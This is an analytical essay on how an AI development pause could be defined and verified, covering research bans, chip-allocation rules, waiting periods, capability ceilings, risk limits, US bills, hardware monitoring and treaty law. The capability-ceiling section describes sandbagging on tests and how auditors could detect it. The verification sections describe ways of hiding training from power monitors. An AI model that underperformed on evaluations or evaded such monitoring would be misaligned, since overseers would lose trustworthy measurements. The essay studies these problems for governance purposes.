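The ban could also hold back safety research. A developer who found a better way to train models to be honest could not use it in a monitored run until the agency approved it, because it would be a new method. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be as narrow as possible, and they expect a long halt to give safety researchers the time they need. Some of those researchers hope that AI will do much of the work, which would require fairly capable models. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such models may be unable to solve the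 hard problems or may not be trustworthy, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated safety research, but developers would still have to wait for approval to use new safety methods.

The vague boundaries are harder to defend. Six improvements of 20 percent each would together make training three times as efficient if their gains did not overlap. That is a normal year's progress by the treaty's estimate, yet none of the six dramatically reduces the computation needed. *Article VIII*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, is broader. It restricts anything that makes frontier models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into approaches beyond machine learning. This version would cover the six small improvements, but also a way to run an existing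 chatbot on less electricity.

Scher and colleagues leave such questions to the research division, which can advise researchers and redraw the boundaries. This would help an honest researcher who asks before starting work. In a reciprocal pause, however, the division's American and Chinese members would each have an incentive to classify the other side's most promising work as prohibited.

### Rules on how companies use their chips

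An allocation rule limits the share of a company's computation that can go to research and training, so no one has to judge individual experiments. The AI Futures Project included two such rules in a list of four options for slowing American companies, published in August 2026.

Under the simpler rule, a company uses 100 percent of its computation to run models for outside customers, and any chips it can't use this way stand idle. The AI Futures Project considers this a full pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The rule stops pretraining, post-training, distillation and the small experiments behind algorithmic research. Customers can still buy as much inference as they like, but the company can't run agents on its own research or collect solutions for later training.

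However, a company that expected the rule could generate training data in advance, and its engineers could keep looking for cheaper ways to run existing models. The rule might also help competitors it doesn't bind. Because all its chips would be serving customers, a company would probably sell more inference at lower prices, and a foreign developer could buy that inference to distill the company's model.

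Customers could also do some of the forbidden work for the company. An outside firm could use the model to generate reinforcement learning rollouts, grade them and sell them back, and the computation would still count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to stop buying AI-generated data and to stop training on customer data. These bans would matter most under its second rule, which allows some training.

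The second rule reserves at least 70 percent of computation for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The company publishes the code and results of its safety research, with approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. It could also donate the computation to safety nonprofits.

If results are published, auditors don't have to decide whether an experiment is really about safety, because a company that used computation set aside for safety to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might run their safety experiments on outdated code to avoid revealing their current methods, which would make the results less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the arrangement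 works. Another drawback of publication, in a pause between rival states, is that countries outside the agreement could read the results too.

The AI Futures Project modeled the second rule's effects from the point when AI fully automates programming. It assumed that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the company's computation would. Under that assumption, the rule has the same effect as a 90 percent minimum for customers. The rule gains time mostly while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research.

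Tadepalli's formula for research progress gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If a company normally uses 60 percent of its computation for development and the rule reduces this to an effective 10 percent, progress falls to about 45 percent of its former pace. It falls further if AI agents do much of the labor, because they also need chips.

But a fixed percentage restricts a company less as it buys more chips. If its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, the company would regain its original amount of development computation in under two years. Even at the start, a company with a million H100s could use 5 percent of them, or 50,000 chips, which at 40 percent of top speed perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, fifty times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. The second rule therefore slows research, post-training and distillation without stopping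 any of them, and a pause would still need a separate limit on large runs.

### Waiting periods for new models

A third kind of rule limits how soon a company can use a new model for AI research. Amodei says this would control recursive self-improvement without banning every use of AI in AI development. For years, Anthropic has used its models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants the law to distinguish such uses from models building their own successors without human involvement, which he considers dangerous.

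As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days initially, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months.

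The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the longer one Amodei recommends to investor pressure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. On that assumption, the company would gain only 84 days in total, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

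The table extends this calculation to the longer waits. The last column assumes that a company finishes a new frontier model every four months.

| Waiting period | Total over six generations | Share of the time the newest model is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 12% |
| 60 days | 360 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 540 days | 75% |
| 9 months | 4.5 years | 100% |

The totals overstate the delay, because research continues with older models. Under the nine-month rule, the AIs doing a company's research would always be two or three models behind its best one. The AI Futures Project expects this rule to allow faster progress than its allocation rule while AI is weak and slower progress once AI is strong. The nine-month rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the training of its successor. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason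 to object, because if they are right, the rule would hardly slow anything.

AISI's hacking tests suggest that a company with enough chips could make up part of the lag by running its older models for longer, though this may work less well for AI research than for hacking.

A waiting period restricts some gray-zone activities more than others. It slows algorithmic research to the extent that the newest AI does it, but does not restrict human researchers. The company can still post-train the new model and sell access to it. Whether distillation is allowed depends on the wording of the rule. Anthropic's promise covers research, so the company could argue that using the new model to write training data is production work. Amodei's proposed law would forbid any use that enhances the capabilities of future frontier models, which would include writing their training data. Distilling the new model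 into a small, cheap one might still be legal, since the small model would not be at the frontier.

The start date of a waiting period also needs careful wording, because developers can use a model before its training ends. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, ran on a model that was still in training. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when training ends, so taken literally it would not forbid AI research with an unfinished model. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

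A waiting period restricts less as a pause goes on. If nobody trains a new model, even the newest existing one becomes available after nine months, and the rule then forbids nothing. If the pause allows post-training, each update could start a new waiting period. But Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release many small updates and never have to wait.

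### Ceilings on capability

A capability ceiling prohibits a company from training or using a model above a certain level of capability. In principle it covers every gray-zone activity, because it applies no matter how the model became so capable, but in practice its coverage depends on how the parties measure capability.

One possible measure is pretraining loss. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a certain milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

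A limit on pretraining loss would have treated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as equally capable, because they share a pretrained base, although R1 is far better at mathematics. Such a limit would restrict the use of algorithmic research in pretraining, since better methods lower the loss, but it would miss most post-training and all inference scaling.

The AI Futures Project suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, or a similar index focused on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. Some of the tests would be private so that companies could not train for them. Such an index would measure gains from post-training and distillation as well as pretraining, and from inference scaling if the testers use enough computation. AISI's results depended so much on the token budget that the choice of budget could determine whether a model exceeds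 the ceiling.

A developer near the ceiling has a reason to make its model look weaker. It could train the model to do badly when it recognizes a test of AI research skills, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks. A model with a hidden skill should recover it after a little training, whereas one without the skill would need much more. AI auditors could also search the company's records for training meant to lower the model's scores.

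A company could also get under a capability ceiling in less obvious ways that require no deception by the model. It could submit the model for testing without its best software tools, or finish pretraining but put off reinforcement learning until after the test. A ceiling should therefore require new tests after each significant update, but the tests would have to be cheap enough to run that often.

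A ceiling also has to apply before anyone knows how capable the finished model will be. A company could test the model at intervals during training and stop when the model came close to the ceiling. This works if capability rises gradually, but a jump between two tests would leave the company with a prohibited model.

### Limits on risk

Capability is an imperfect measure of danger, since a capable model under good control may be safer than a weaker one without safeguards. The AI Futures Project's fourth option therefore limits risk directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

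The figure comes from an example with three companies. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover along the way. The AI Futures Project guesses that the rule could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. It admits that even the monthly limit is enormous compared with aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

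The monthly limit keeps total risk near the 40 percent target only if the rule doesn't slow the companies down. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months create a total risk of about 42 percent. If the rule doubles that period to three years, the total rises to 66 percent. To hold it at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the monthly limit to about half a percent. A rule that limits risk per month therefore also needs to limit the total.

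All four gray-zone activities count toward such a limit if they make a company more dangerous. Unlike a compute cap, the limit rewards a developer for choosing a safer but less efficient method, or for withdrawing a model it catches misbehaving. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal system if governments run it well, but lists serious weaknesses. The assessors may be wrong, companies will pressure them, and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it dislikes. Rival states would also have to agree on assessors, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of an AI takeover to within a percentage point.

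A limit could instead be based on more ordinary harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential bill, drafted by Anthropic and obtained by Politico, that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Courts and insurers have experience with such figures, but someone still has to predict what a model will do, which is hardest for new abilities.

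### Bills in Congress

Amodei's proposed legislation combines several of these rules. Besides the waiting period, according to Parekh's summary, it would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to Pachocki's common limits, except that a government would enforce them.

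As of early December 2026, Congress has passed nothing like it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to a pause because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits could in principle cover every gray-zone activity, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The bill is still a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released in November by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, outlines civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate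 danger. That power would not help much against gradual improvement, because individual updates may not look like emergencies.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The company could still improve a model in private and use it for research, unless the regulator used its other powers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

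A fourth bill goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI, ban systems with certain precursor traits and pause advanced development, according to the Reason article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would have to define recursive self-improvement, and a broad definition could outlaw using AI to write data-filtering code, which companies have done for years.

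These bills would bind American companies whatever China does. Congress could use one of them to carry out the American half of a reciprocal pause, but it would need to add a provision that lifts the limits if China resumes training.

### Clarity, coverage and cost

| Rule | Clarity | Coverage of gray-zone activity | Harmless work it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban with approved methods | Low for research that is partly general and partly applied | Algorithmic research and new training methods, but little distillation or inference scaling | New safety methods, more efficient chips |
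| 100% external inference | High, once the parties define an outside customer | Everything a company does with its own chips | Safety experiments and repairs to existing models |
| 70% external inference, 25% published safety research | Fairly high | Slows most activities and stops none | Some medical and scientific model development |
| Waiting period | High for the date, low for what counts as AI research | Research with the newest models | Little, if safety work is exempt |
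| Capability ceiling | Depends on the test | Whatever the test can detect | Useful models above the ceiling |
| Risk limit | Low | Anything the assessors consider dangerous | Little, if their judgment is good |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar tradeoff in the conditions for relaxing an agreement. A condition that accurately reflects the danger is usually harder to judge unambiguously, and companies with money at stake will try to meet it without regard to its purpose. The same is true of limits. For example, the share of chips that serve outside customers is easy to define but only loosely related to danger, while an estimate of takeover risk addresses the danger directly but can be disputed endlessly.

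For a pause of a few months, the 100 percent rule looks best, because it stops the most activity and requires the fewest judgments. It does more harm the longer it lasts, since companies can't repair faults in existing models or test new safety methods on their own chips. A pause of several years would have to allow some safety training, and probably some medical and scientific work. It would then need a limit on large runs and a list of approved methods to keep that training from improving general abilities. It would also need a research ban for laboratories too small for an allocation rule to matter. A waiting period would be most useful after the pause, when companies have new models again.

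## What a rival could verify

A pause of several years would need rules on research and methods as well as a limit on large runs, and each side would want to check that the other obeyed them. Evidence could be physical, such as a data center's power draw, or digital, such as code and network traffic, or it could come from people who know what their employer is doing. A large pretraining run leaves plenty of all three, but gray-zone activities leave much less, and most of it looks like permitted work.

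### Algorithmic research

Small experiments leave almost no physical trace. About half of the pretraining innovations that Barnett counted needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher considers a cluster that small "effectively undetectable". Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world, but did not study the question in detail. Larger tests need more chips and are easier to find. Since many ideas fail at scale, researchers in a secret program without large tests would not know which of their discoveries worked.

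Researchers are harder to hide than chips. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program without anyone noticing.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, for checking a research ban like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Eight target covert projects, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective of these. One possible model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A rival could also demand an inspection at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member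 has ever done so.

Twelve mechanisms apply to organizations that inspectors already know about, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. For these, Scher prefers automated checks, in which an AI system would read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so the company could keep its methods secret. Inspectors would still have to ensure the company submitted everything and the AI reviewer was competent and hard to trick. Human auditors could also work in the company full time, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

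Another five mechanisms concern declared chips, whose location and owner the inspectors know. Scher especially values one that the draft treaty requires, reviewing training code for new methods. But a review can reveal a new method only once the developer uses it, which may be long after the research.

The last three mechanisms are meant to prevent the development and spread of AI models that can do AI research, and to keep today's methods and data secret. They reduce the number of people who could break the ban, but provide no evidence about what those people are doing.

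Scher thinks governments could easily set up whistleblower channels, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees, whereas chip monitoring needs a lot of research first. Even the easy mechanisms are untested against secret AI research, since their record comes from fields like finance and chemical weapons, where violators usually have to move money or materials. Some have a poor record even there. For example, the CIA and NSA give all their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening.

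Human evidence will also become less useful as AI systems take over the work, because AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. But Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems intensively than to monitoring people that way.

### Telling training from inference

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) change a model's parameters, and inspectors can measure signs of this on declared chips. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so it also uses more energy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the clearest sign is a brief drop in the chip's power draw at the end of each training step. The drop occurs because the chip is updating the parameters, and memory speed limits this phase.

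Researchers clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, an Nvidia chip newer than the H100, and recorded the current for five seconds at a time as it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs.

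Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by training a detector only on the operator's declared work and flagging everything else. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole data center. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, and their detector looks for that rhythm.

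All four tests included training that the operator had disguised.

| Test | Hardware | All or undisguised training | Hardest disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | 3.06% of readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added rule | Part of the 3% of errors |
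| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% detected | 87% of runs detected within a day | 1% per five-minute reading, about 0.1% per day-long run |

Even these low error rates would produce many false alarms across thousands of chips. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 chips, of which 100 are secretly training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, one round of readings would flag 99 of the 100, but also about 300 of the other chips, so about three out of four flags would be false. Inspectors could reduce false flags by taking more readings or setting a stricter threshold, though a stricter threshold would miss more training.

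The operator controls the software that reports a chip's readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's detector needs tamper-proof hardware that does not exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that inspectors can use even if they trust neither the chip nor the computer around it, but these signals indicate how heavily a chip is being used more than what it is doing.

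An external probe avoids this problem, but inspectors need physical access to the chips, and both probe studies used a single H200. Kimpson's detector also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm was on 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. With another faulty setup, the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes without any warning. Inspectors can catch some of these faults by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off.

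The data center meter would be the least intrusive of the four, but its results come entirely from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that permitted fine-tuning would set it off, and that a rival could not tell how large a run is from the rhythm alone. Under a treaty that allows post-training up to 10^23 FLOP, an alarm would show that some training was probably going on, but not that anyone had broken a rule.

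### Why reinforcement learning is hard to classify

Generating rollouts for RL is the same kind of work as serving customers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that rollouts take up most of an RL run's time, and *Jet-RL* (2026) calls them the most expensive part of the process. *ROSE* (2026) reports that the teams responsible for rollouts and for serving customers often work on the same inference software.

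The RL system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference. If all of them ran at once, a perfect detector of parameter updates would flag only the training chips, which are 18 percent of the total. An inspector who counted only those would underestimate the chip-hours in the run by a factor of 5.5.

Traffic between the two groups of chips might provide better evidence. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training machines that sends new weights to a larger group of inference machines after each update. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one copy of the weights is 200 gigabytes. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model serving customers usually stays the same over many requests, whereas in RL the model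 changes repeatedly and the same tasks recur. An inspector with access to the internal network could look for frequent weight transfers and recurring tasks.

None of the four tests tried this or listed RL among its workloads, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, which would permit inference but block large training runs. But the paper lists many drawbacks and notes that such limits are specific to today's pretraining methods. Generating rollouts is inference, so the limits would presumably not affect most of an RL run.

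### Power as a measure of computation

A compute threshold also requires inspectors to know how much computation took place. A power meter seems suited to this because every operation takes energy:

E = r × C + E₀

An inspector could calculate the number of operations performed over a period from the total energy used, if they knew the average energy per operation and the energy used for cooling and other overhead. But the energy per operation depends on factors such as the number format and the chip's voltage, which the operator controls and a power meter cannot measure.

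In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much computation could be hidden from inspectors who monitor power use. In the worst case, power data alone cannot rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips run faster in some formats than in others. In a practical test, they hid at least 41 percent. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden computation falls to 5.9 percent.

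If the same fractions applied to a data center with 10,000 H100s, hidden work would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three days at 41 percent of capacity and in about 20 days at 5.9 percent. A meter can therefore support other evidence but is too imprecise to enforce the draft treaty's limit by itself.

### Distillation

When one company distills another's model, the victim has the best records. Anthropic could tell from its logs how many exchanges took place, which accounts were involved and which abilities users targeted. The logs don't record what anyone did with the answers, and outsiders can't check the attribution without seeing the logs.

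The training itself takes little compute. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform the 2 × 10^21 FLOP needed to train DeepSeek's largest Qwen-based student of R1 in about a week. A probe on a declared chip might recognize this as fine-tuning, but the electrical current it measures does not reveal who wrote the training text.

Inspectors would therefore have to examine the data. Scher suggests that developers keep a log of it. Inspectors would confirm that the model trained on the logged data, then search that data for AI-written text. Researchers have proposed methods for confirming this, but Scher says they need more work before anyone can use them. The search would often be inconclusive, because so much text on the internet now comes from language models, and recognizing AI-written text is easier than identifying the model that wrote it. A company would also have to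 let a rival's inspectors, or at least their software, read the data, which is one of its most valuable secrets.

Outsiders can also test the finished model. If it has become much better while its developer reports no training, the improvement needs an explanation. But it could come from distillation, RL or a secret pretraining run, and Scher regards unexplained gains only as a reason to investigate further. Evaluators also need access to the model, which a developer may keep private. If a company distills its own model, no competitor will have logs of it, so the evidence would have to come from the company's own records or employees.

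### Inference scaling

A rival could easily notice a busy data center and use physical evidence, such as its power draw, to estimate how much inference it runs. That evidence would not show what the inference is for, because power draw may look the same whether the chips serve millions of customers or run 10,000 agents on AI research.

To learn the purpose, a person or program has to read the prompts and answers. AI companies already scan them for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covers everything would be much harder. Scanning is also one of the most intrusive measures, because it would include customers' private conversations. A less intrusive rule would let chips run only approved models. Scher compares it to the copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

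Checking which model produced an answer is more promising. *DiFR* (2025) compares the answer with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. Rounding differences make an exact match unlikely even when the operator is honest, so the method measures how far the two diverge. Within 300 tokens, it could tell a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a random sample from the compressed model looked more suspicious than a random honest one over 99.9% of the time. A second version, which compares the model's internal activity, needed only two tokens.

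In principle, such a check could reveal that RL had changed a supposedly frozen model, although a few updates may alter the model's answers less than compressing it to 4 bits does. It cannot show whether a permitted model's answers went to a customer, a research agent or a training set.

The check also covers only the work that the operator declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data center. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches this traffic. The paper leaves open how to check that the declared work obeys the rules.

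Cryptography might eventually make some of this verification less intrusive. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs would suit two rivals, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that they still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for routine training of large models.

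### Finding hidden clusters

Checks of declared chips are useless if the other side keeps enough undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can still find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The last column of the table shows how long each cluster would take to reach the draft treaty's limit at 40 percent of top speed.

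| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-meter container | 9.5 months |

Satellites can recognize the largest of these sites because their cooling equipment is unusual for such small buildings. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

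The figure of 10,000 rests on that single open-source test. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that nobody is hiding the facility and count only specialized AI chips. If someone is hiding it, they cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public, which would let them detect smaller clusters.

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, which gives a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Future production is easier to control because only a few companies can make such chips. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the main problem is the chips made before the pause.

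*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects whistleblowers and the tracking of chip deliveries to remain useful even if developers spread their work over many small clusters. It also suggests checking the design of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

The problem is more serious at lower thresholds. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors would have plenty of time to find it. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have three days. Small experiments need so little computation that no realistic search for buildings would find them all.

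### Cooperation between rivals

In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, whose twelve authors include American and Chinese researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) propose turning broad goals into concrete claims that each side can check. They discuss oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary approaches. Inspectors would presumably belong to the first, cryptographic methods to the second, and monitoring equipment in data centers to the third. They think verification could allow more cooperation, but they don't present any of the mechanisms as ready to deploy. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, more testing and the involvement of governments and industry. They also want the two sides to develop the tools in a way that both can trust.

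Other assessments are more confident. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to records, hardware and employees could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible for large runs at known companies, but less convincing for a few dozen chips in an office building or for research inside a military program.

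National security limits what either government will let the other see. Barnett warns that states may refuse inspections of military data centers and classified research programs. Even if a site contains nothing forbidden, the rival can't confirm that without access. As a last resort, Barnett notes, a country could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm it, but it would lose the income from serving existing models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that disputes over access, verification and security will strain the planned talks between the two governments.

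Building the necessary institutions may also take too long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. A pause signed in the next year or two would have to rely mostly on inspectors, company records, interviews and national intelligence, with power sensors as an experimental addition.

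The ratings in the last table are rough judgments. "Confidence" means how sure a rival could be of detecting the activity if it took place. All rows except the last assume that inspectors know where the chips are.

| Activity | Best available evidence | Confidence | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small algorithmic experiments | Whistleblowers, interviews, automated review of code | Low to medium | High, since inspectors need research code |
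| Use of a new method in a large run | Review of training code before approval | Fairly high | High |
| Fine-tuning | Current probes on chips, training logs | Medium; good results, but only in small tests | Medium |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates on training chips, regular transfers of new weights | Low to medium; no tests on RL | Medium to high |
| Distillation of a rival's model | The rival's customer logs, review of training data | Medium for large-scale collection, low for training | High for data review |
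| Distillation of one's own model | Internal records, employees | Low without inspectors inside the company | High |
| Inference scaling | Power draw for the amount, prompts and answers for the purpose | High for the amount, low for the purpose | Low for power, very high for content |
| Any of these on a hidden cluster | Intelligence, whistleblowers, chip sales records, satellites | Medium above 10,000 H100-equivalents, low below | Low for satellites, high for searches |

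## When such work counts as defection

Suppose inspectors find 10,000 chips running reinforcement learning (RL) in a declared data center during a pause. Their government has to decide whether the other side has broken the agreement, got around it, or done something the agreement allows. Depending on the answer, it could resume its own training, demand talks or do nothing.

### Breach, defeat of the purpose and lawful use

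A breach of the text is conduct that the agreement's wording forbids. If a pause caps new pretraining runs at 10^24 FLOP, a secret run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is a breach, whatever the model's intended use.

Conduct defeats the purpose of a pause agreement if it complies with the text but takes away what the other side hoped to gain. Suppose both sides paused so that safety researchers could catch up before any model learned to plan a biological attack. If one side then uses reinforcement learning to teach an existing model to do this, it has respected the cap but removed the other side's reason for pausing.

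Lawful use is anything else that the agreement's text allows, even if it helps one side more than the other. Countries that agree to stop one activity normally remain free to compete in others, so a company that attracts more customers during a pause has not wronged its rival.

Lawful use is often hard to tell from defeating the pause's purpose, because the parties may have had different purposes. A government that never stated its aim can't fairly accuse the other side of defeating it. For example, distillation by a follower doesn't undermine a pause meant to keep the world's best model from getting better, but it seriously undermines one meant to limit how many developers have such a model or to preserve the leader's lead.

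### What treaty law would allow

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs how states interpret treaties and respond when another party breaks them. The United States signed but never ratified it, although American officials accept many of its rules as customary law.

Article 31 requires the parties to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in light of their context (which includes the preamble) and the treaty's object and purpose. If a developer trains a finished model on another ten trillion tokens of ordinary text and calls this post-training, a good-faith reader would still call it pretraining. But the purpose only helps to interpret words that are in the treaty. Practicing programming tasks through RL is not pretraining in the ordinary sense, and interpreting the word to include it would add a new rule. The parties can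 prevent this dispute by defining the term, since Article 31 also lets them give a word a special meaning.

The parties' later conduct under the treaty also matters if it shows that they agree on how to interpret it. If both sides openly fine-tune their models for a year and neither objects, either would find it hard to claim that the treaty forbids fine-tuning. A government that considers a gray-zone activity a violation should therefore object early.

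Article 18 forbids defeating a treaty's object and purpose only before the treaty enters into force. It binds states that have signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, and states that have consented to be bound and are waiting for it to take effect. A government that signed a pause and then let a company rush through a very large pretraining run before the start date might violate Article 18. Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 requires each party to perform it in good faith. A rival could argue that a very large RL run breaks that duty, but this would be much harder to establish than a run that exceeded the cap.

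Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties determines when one party's breach releases the others. The breach must be material, meaning that a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose". If the treaty is between two states, the other state may then end it or suspend all or part of it. If there are more parties, each of the others may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a material breach of a pause among competitors probably would.

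Article 60 requires a violation, so work that the treaty's text allows does not release the other side under it, however badly that work defeats the treaty's purpose. The article is strict even about small violations, because the test is whether the violated provision is essential, regardless of how serious the violation is. A run of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore arguably entitle the other side to end the whole treaty. The parties can avoid this by writing their own scale of responses into the treaty, which Article 60 allows.

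They would also want a faster procedure, because competitors are only a few months apart. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

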